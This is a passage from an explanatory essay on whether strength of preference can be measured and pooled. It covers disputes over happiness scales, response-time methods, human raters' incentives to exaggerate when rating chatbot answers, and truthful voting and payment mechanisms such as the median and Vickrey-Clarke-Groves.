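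### The dispute over happiness scales

Economists who study happiness have argued about the same problems for longer. According to the Happier Lives Institute's *The Comparability of Subjective Scales*, economists largely gave up measuring people's feelings after Robbins, and interest began to return in the 1970s. Much of the newer work compares groups' average answers to survey questions that offer a few responses, such as "not too happy", "pretty happy" and "very happy".

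Suppose everyone in one group is "pretty happy", while another group splits evenly between "very happy" and "not too happy". If "very happy" is worth 1, "pretty happy" is worth s and "not too happy" is worth 0, the first group averages s and the second averages 1/2. Which group is happier depends on whether s is above 1/2, and the survey doesn't measure s.

Bond and Lang (2019), in *The sad truth about happiness scales*, argue that almost no comparison of this kind is safe. People who give the same answer can differ in how happy they are, so choosing a value for s isn't enough. Without assumptions about how happiness is distributed, a survey with two answers can rank two groups only if everyone in one group says "happy" and everyone in the other says "unhappy".

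Researchers usually assume that happiness in each group follows a bell curve. Bond and Lang show that if one curve is wider than the other, we can always reverse the averages by rescaling. Suppose the first group has an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, while the second has an average of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 1.2. Now replace each person's happiness h with e^h. Everyone keeps their place in the order and gives the same survey answer. For a bell curve with average μ and standard deviation σ, the new average is

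e^(μ + σ²/2)

After the rescaling, average happiness is 4.48 for the first group and 4.57 for the second, so the second group is now happier. The order changes because the rescaling stretches the top of the scale, where the more varied group has more people. If the less happy group is the less varied one, stretching the bottom of the scale reverses the order instead.

In an empirical appendix, Bond and Lang (2018) applied such rescalings to nine well-known findings, including the effects of marriage, children and disability on happiness, and reversed all of them. Some reversals need more extreme scales than others. In American data, for example, the standard method links higher national income with slightly lower happiness. Moderately stretching the bottom of the scale removes this link, but a statistically significant link in the opposite direction requires a stretch about three times as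 strong.

All of this assumes that people with the same level of happiness give the same answer. Bond and Lang point out that a survey with only three possible answers can't show whether men are happier than women or have lower standards for calling themselves happy. With four or more answers, researchers can test for some differences in standards if happiness follows a bell curve or a rescaled version of one. Bond and Lang found evidence of different standards in every case they could test.

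Kaiser and Lepinteur (2026), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, reply that we should ask how people actually use scales. Their experiments suggest that the steps between scale points are only mildly uneven. They reanalysed over 40,000 estimates from more than 80 papers and found that plausible rescalings usually leave the direction of an effect unchanged but can alter the relative sizes of effects. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks happiness surveys reveal nothing, but it is less reassuring for pooling, because whether B should beat A among the five raters depends on the size of the minority's gain relative to the majority's loss.

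Even if the answers on a scale were perfectly evenly spaced, that wouldn't give people a common unit. The tests for different standards are therefore more relevant to whether people can be compared than Kaiser and Lepinteur's evidence, which is mainly about the spacing of the answers.

### Can response times settle the dispute?

Liu and Netzer (2023) offer another reply in *Happy Times*. Someone who is very happy should answer "happy" easily and quickly, while someone close to the boundary between "happy" and "unhappy" should hesitate. Response times would then show how happiness varies among people who give the same answer, which is the information Bond and Lang found missing.

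An online survey of about 8,000 people tested this by asking a follow-up to each main question. Among people who first said they were "rather happy", those who then chose "very happy" had answered the first question faster on average than those who chose "moderately happy". The same pattern appeared in all 28 comparisons of this kind, and 25 were significant at the 1% level.

Liu and Netzer then derived a test that doesn't assume a bell curve. One group is happier if, at every moment after the question appears, a larger share of that group has already answered "happy" and a smaller share has answered "unhappy". With two possible answers, they could rank groups reliably on satisfaction with work and social life, and on willingness to take risks. They often couldn't rank them on patience, and results for overall happiness were mixed. With three possible answers, the test never succeeded, because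 someone in the middle category moves closer to one boundary while moving away from the other.

To allow for differences in speed, Liu and Netzer in effect divide each person's time by the time they took to state their marital status, a question that needs little thought. If Ana takes 6 seconds over the happiness question and 3 over marital status, while Ben takes 4 and 2, both have a ratio of 2. This corrects for slow reading or clicking, but not for thinking hard about every question on feelings. It also can't show whether Ana and Ben switch from "unhappy" to "happy" at the same level of happiness.

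The method tolerates random differences in speed, so it may work well for averages of large groups. Using the times to weigh Ana's preference against Ben's would be much riskier.

### The incentive to exaggerate

If stronger reported preferences get more weight, raters have a reason to overstate them. Suppose the five raters score the options from 0 to 1, and the majority honestly give their middle option, B, a score of 1/2. B wins 3.5 to 3. If two majority raters give B a 0 instead, A wins 3 to 2.5. The minority can't offset this, because they already give B the highest score and A the lowest.

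Rescaling the scores stops raters from inflating all their numbers, but they can still exaggerate the gap that matters most. A majority rater can double the gap between A and B by swapping the scores of B and C, which changes neither the range nor the standard deviation of their scores.

Paid labelers may have little reason to steer a chatbot they will never use, but they respond to other incentives. Whitfill and Slocum paid about $15 an hour, with bonuses for accuracy, measured by agreement. A labeler with unusually strong feelings about an answer could therefore earn more by naming the amount that others would probably name. Raters could also manipulate response times by clicking faster if they learned that fast answers counted for more.

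### What truthful rules give up

Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that every rule that uses no randomness and can choose any of three or more options either makes one rater a dictator or sometimes lets a rater gain by misreporting. Gibbard's version covers numerical scores as well as rankings.

Using randomness in the rule helps only a little. Aanund Hylland showed in 1980 that with at least three options, any rule that always picks a unanimous favourite and always makes honesty the best strategy must amount to drawing a rater at random and choosing that rater's favourite. Raters then have no reason to exaggerate because strength has no effect, as in a majority vote between two options.

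A developer who wants to score a single response could take the median of the raters' scores. Suppose five raters' honest scores are 2, 3, 5, 7 and 8 out of 10, and each wants the final score to be as close as possible to their own. If the developer uses the average, the rater whose honest score is 7 can raise the final score from 5 to 5.6 by reporting 10. The median would stay at 5, so that rater gains nothing by exaggerating. But it would also stay at 5 if the rater really thought the response deserved a 10, so using the median loses some information about strength.

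Rules that use strength can reward honesty if people pay for their influence. William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves developed the best-known method. Raters state what their preferred option is worth to them, and anyone whose report changes the result pays for the loss this causes the others. Suppose each of the three majority raters would pay £10 to get A instead of B, and each of the two minority raters would pay £20 to get B. B wins by £40 to £30. Without one of the minority raters, A would have won by £30 to £20, so each minority rater pays £10 for a result worth £20 to them.

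If one majority rater claims that A is worth £25, A wins by £45 to £40. That rater must then pay £20, the difference between the others' £40 for B and £20 for A. Since A is worth only £10 to them, lying leaves them £10 worse off. But if two majority raters each claim £100, A would still win if either one were left out, so neither pays anything. The method therefore protects against individual exaggeration but not against collusion.

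It also measures strength in money, which gives rich people more influence. The payments have to leave the group, because raters who shared them equally could gain by misreporting to increase what others pay. And the method works only for people with something at stake. Whitfill and Slocum used hypothetical payments because charging labelers for better chatbot answers would have been difficult. They cite earlier research that found hypothetical and real payments usually produce fairly similar amounts. Much of that research concerned goods that people would use themselves, though, and a labeler who will never need a piece of medical advice can only estimate its worth to someone who does.
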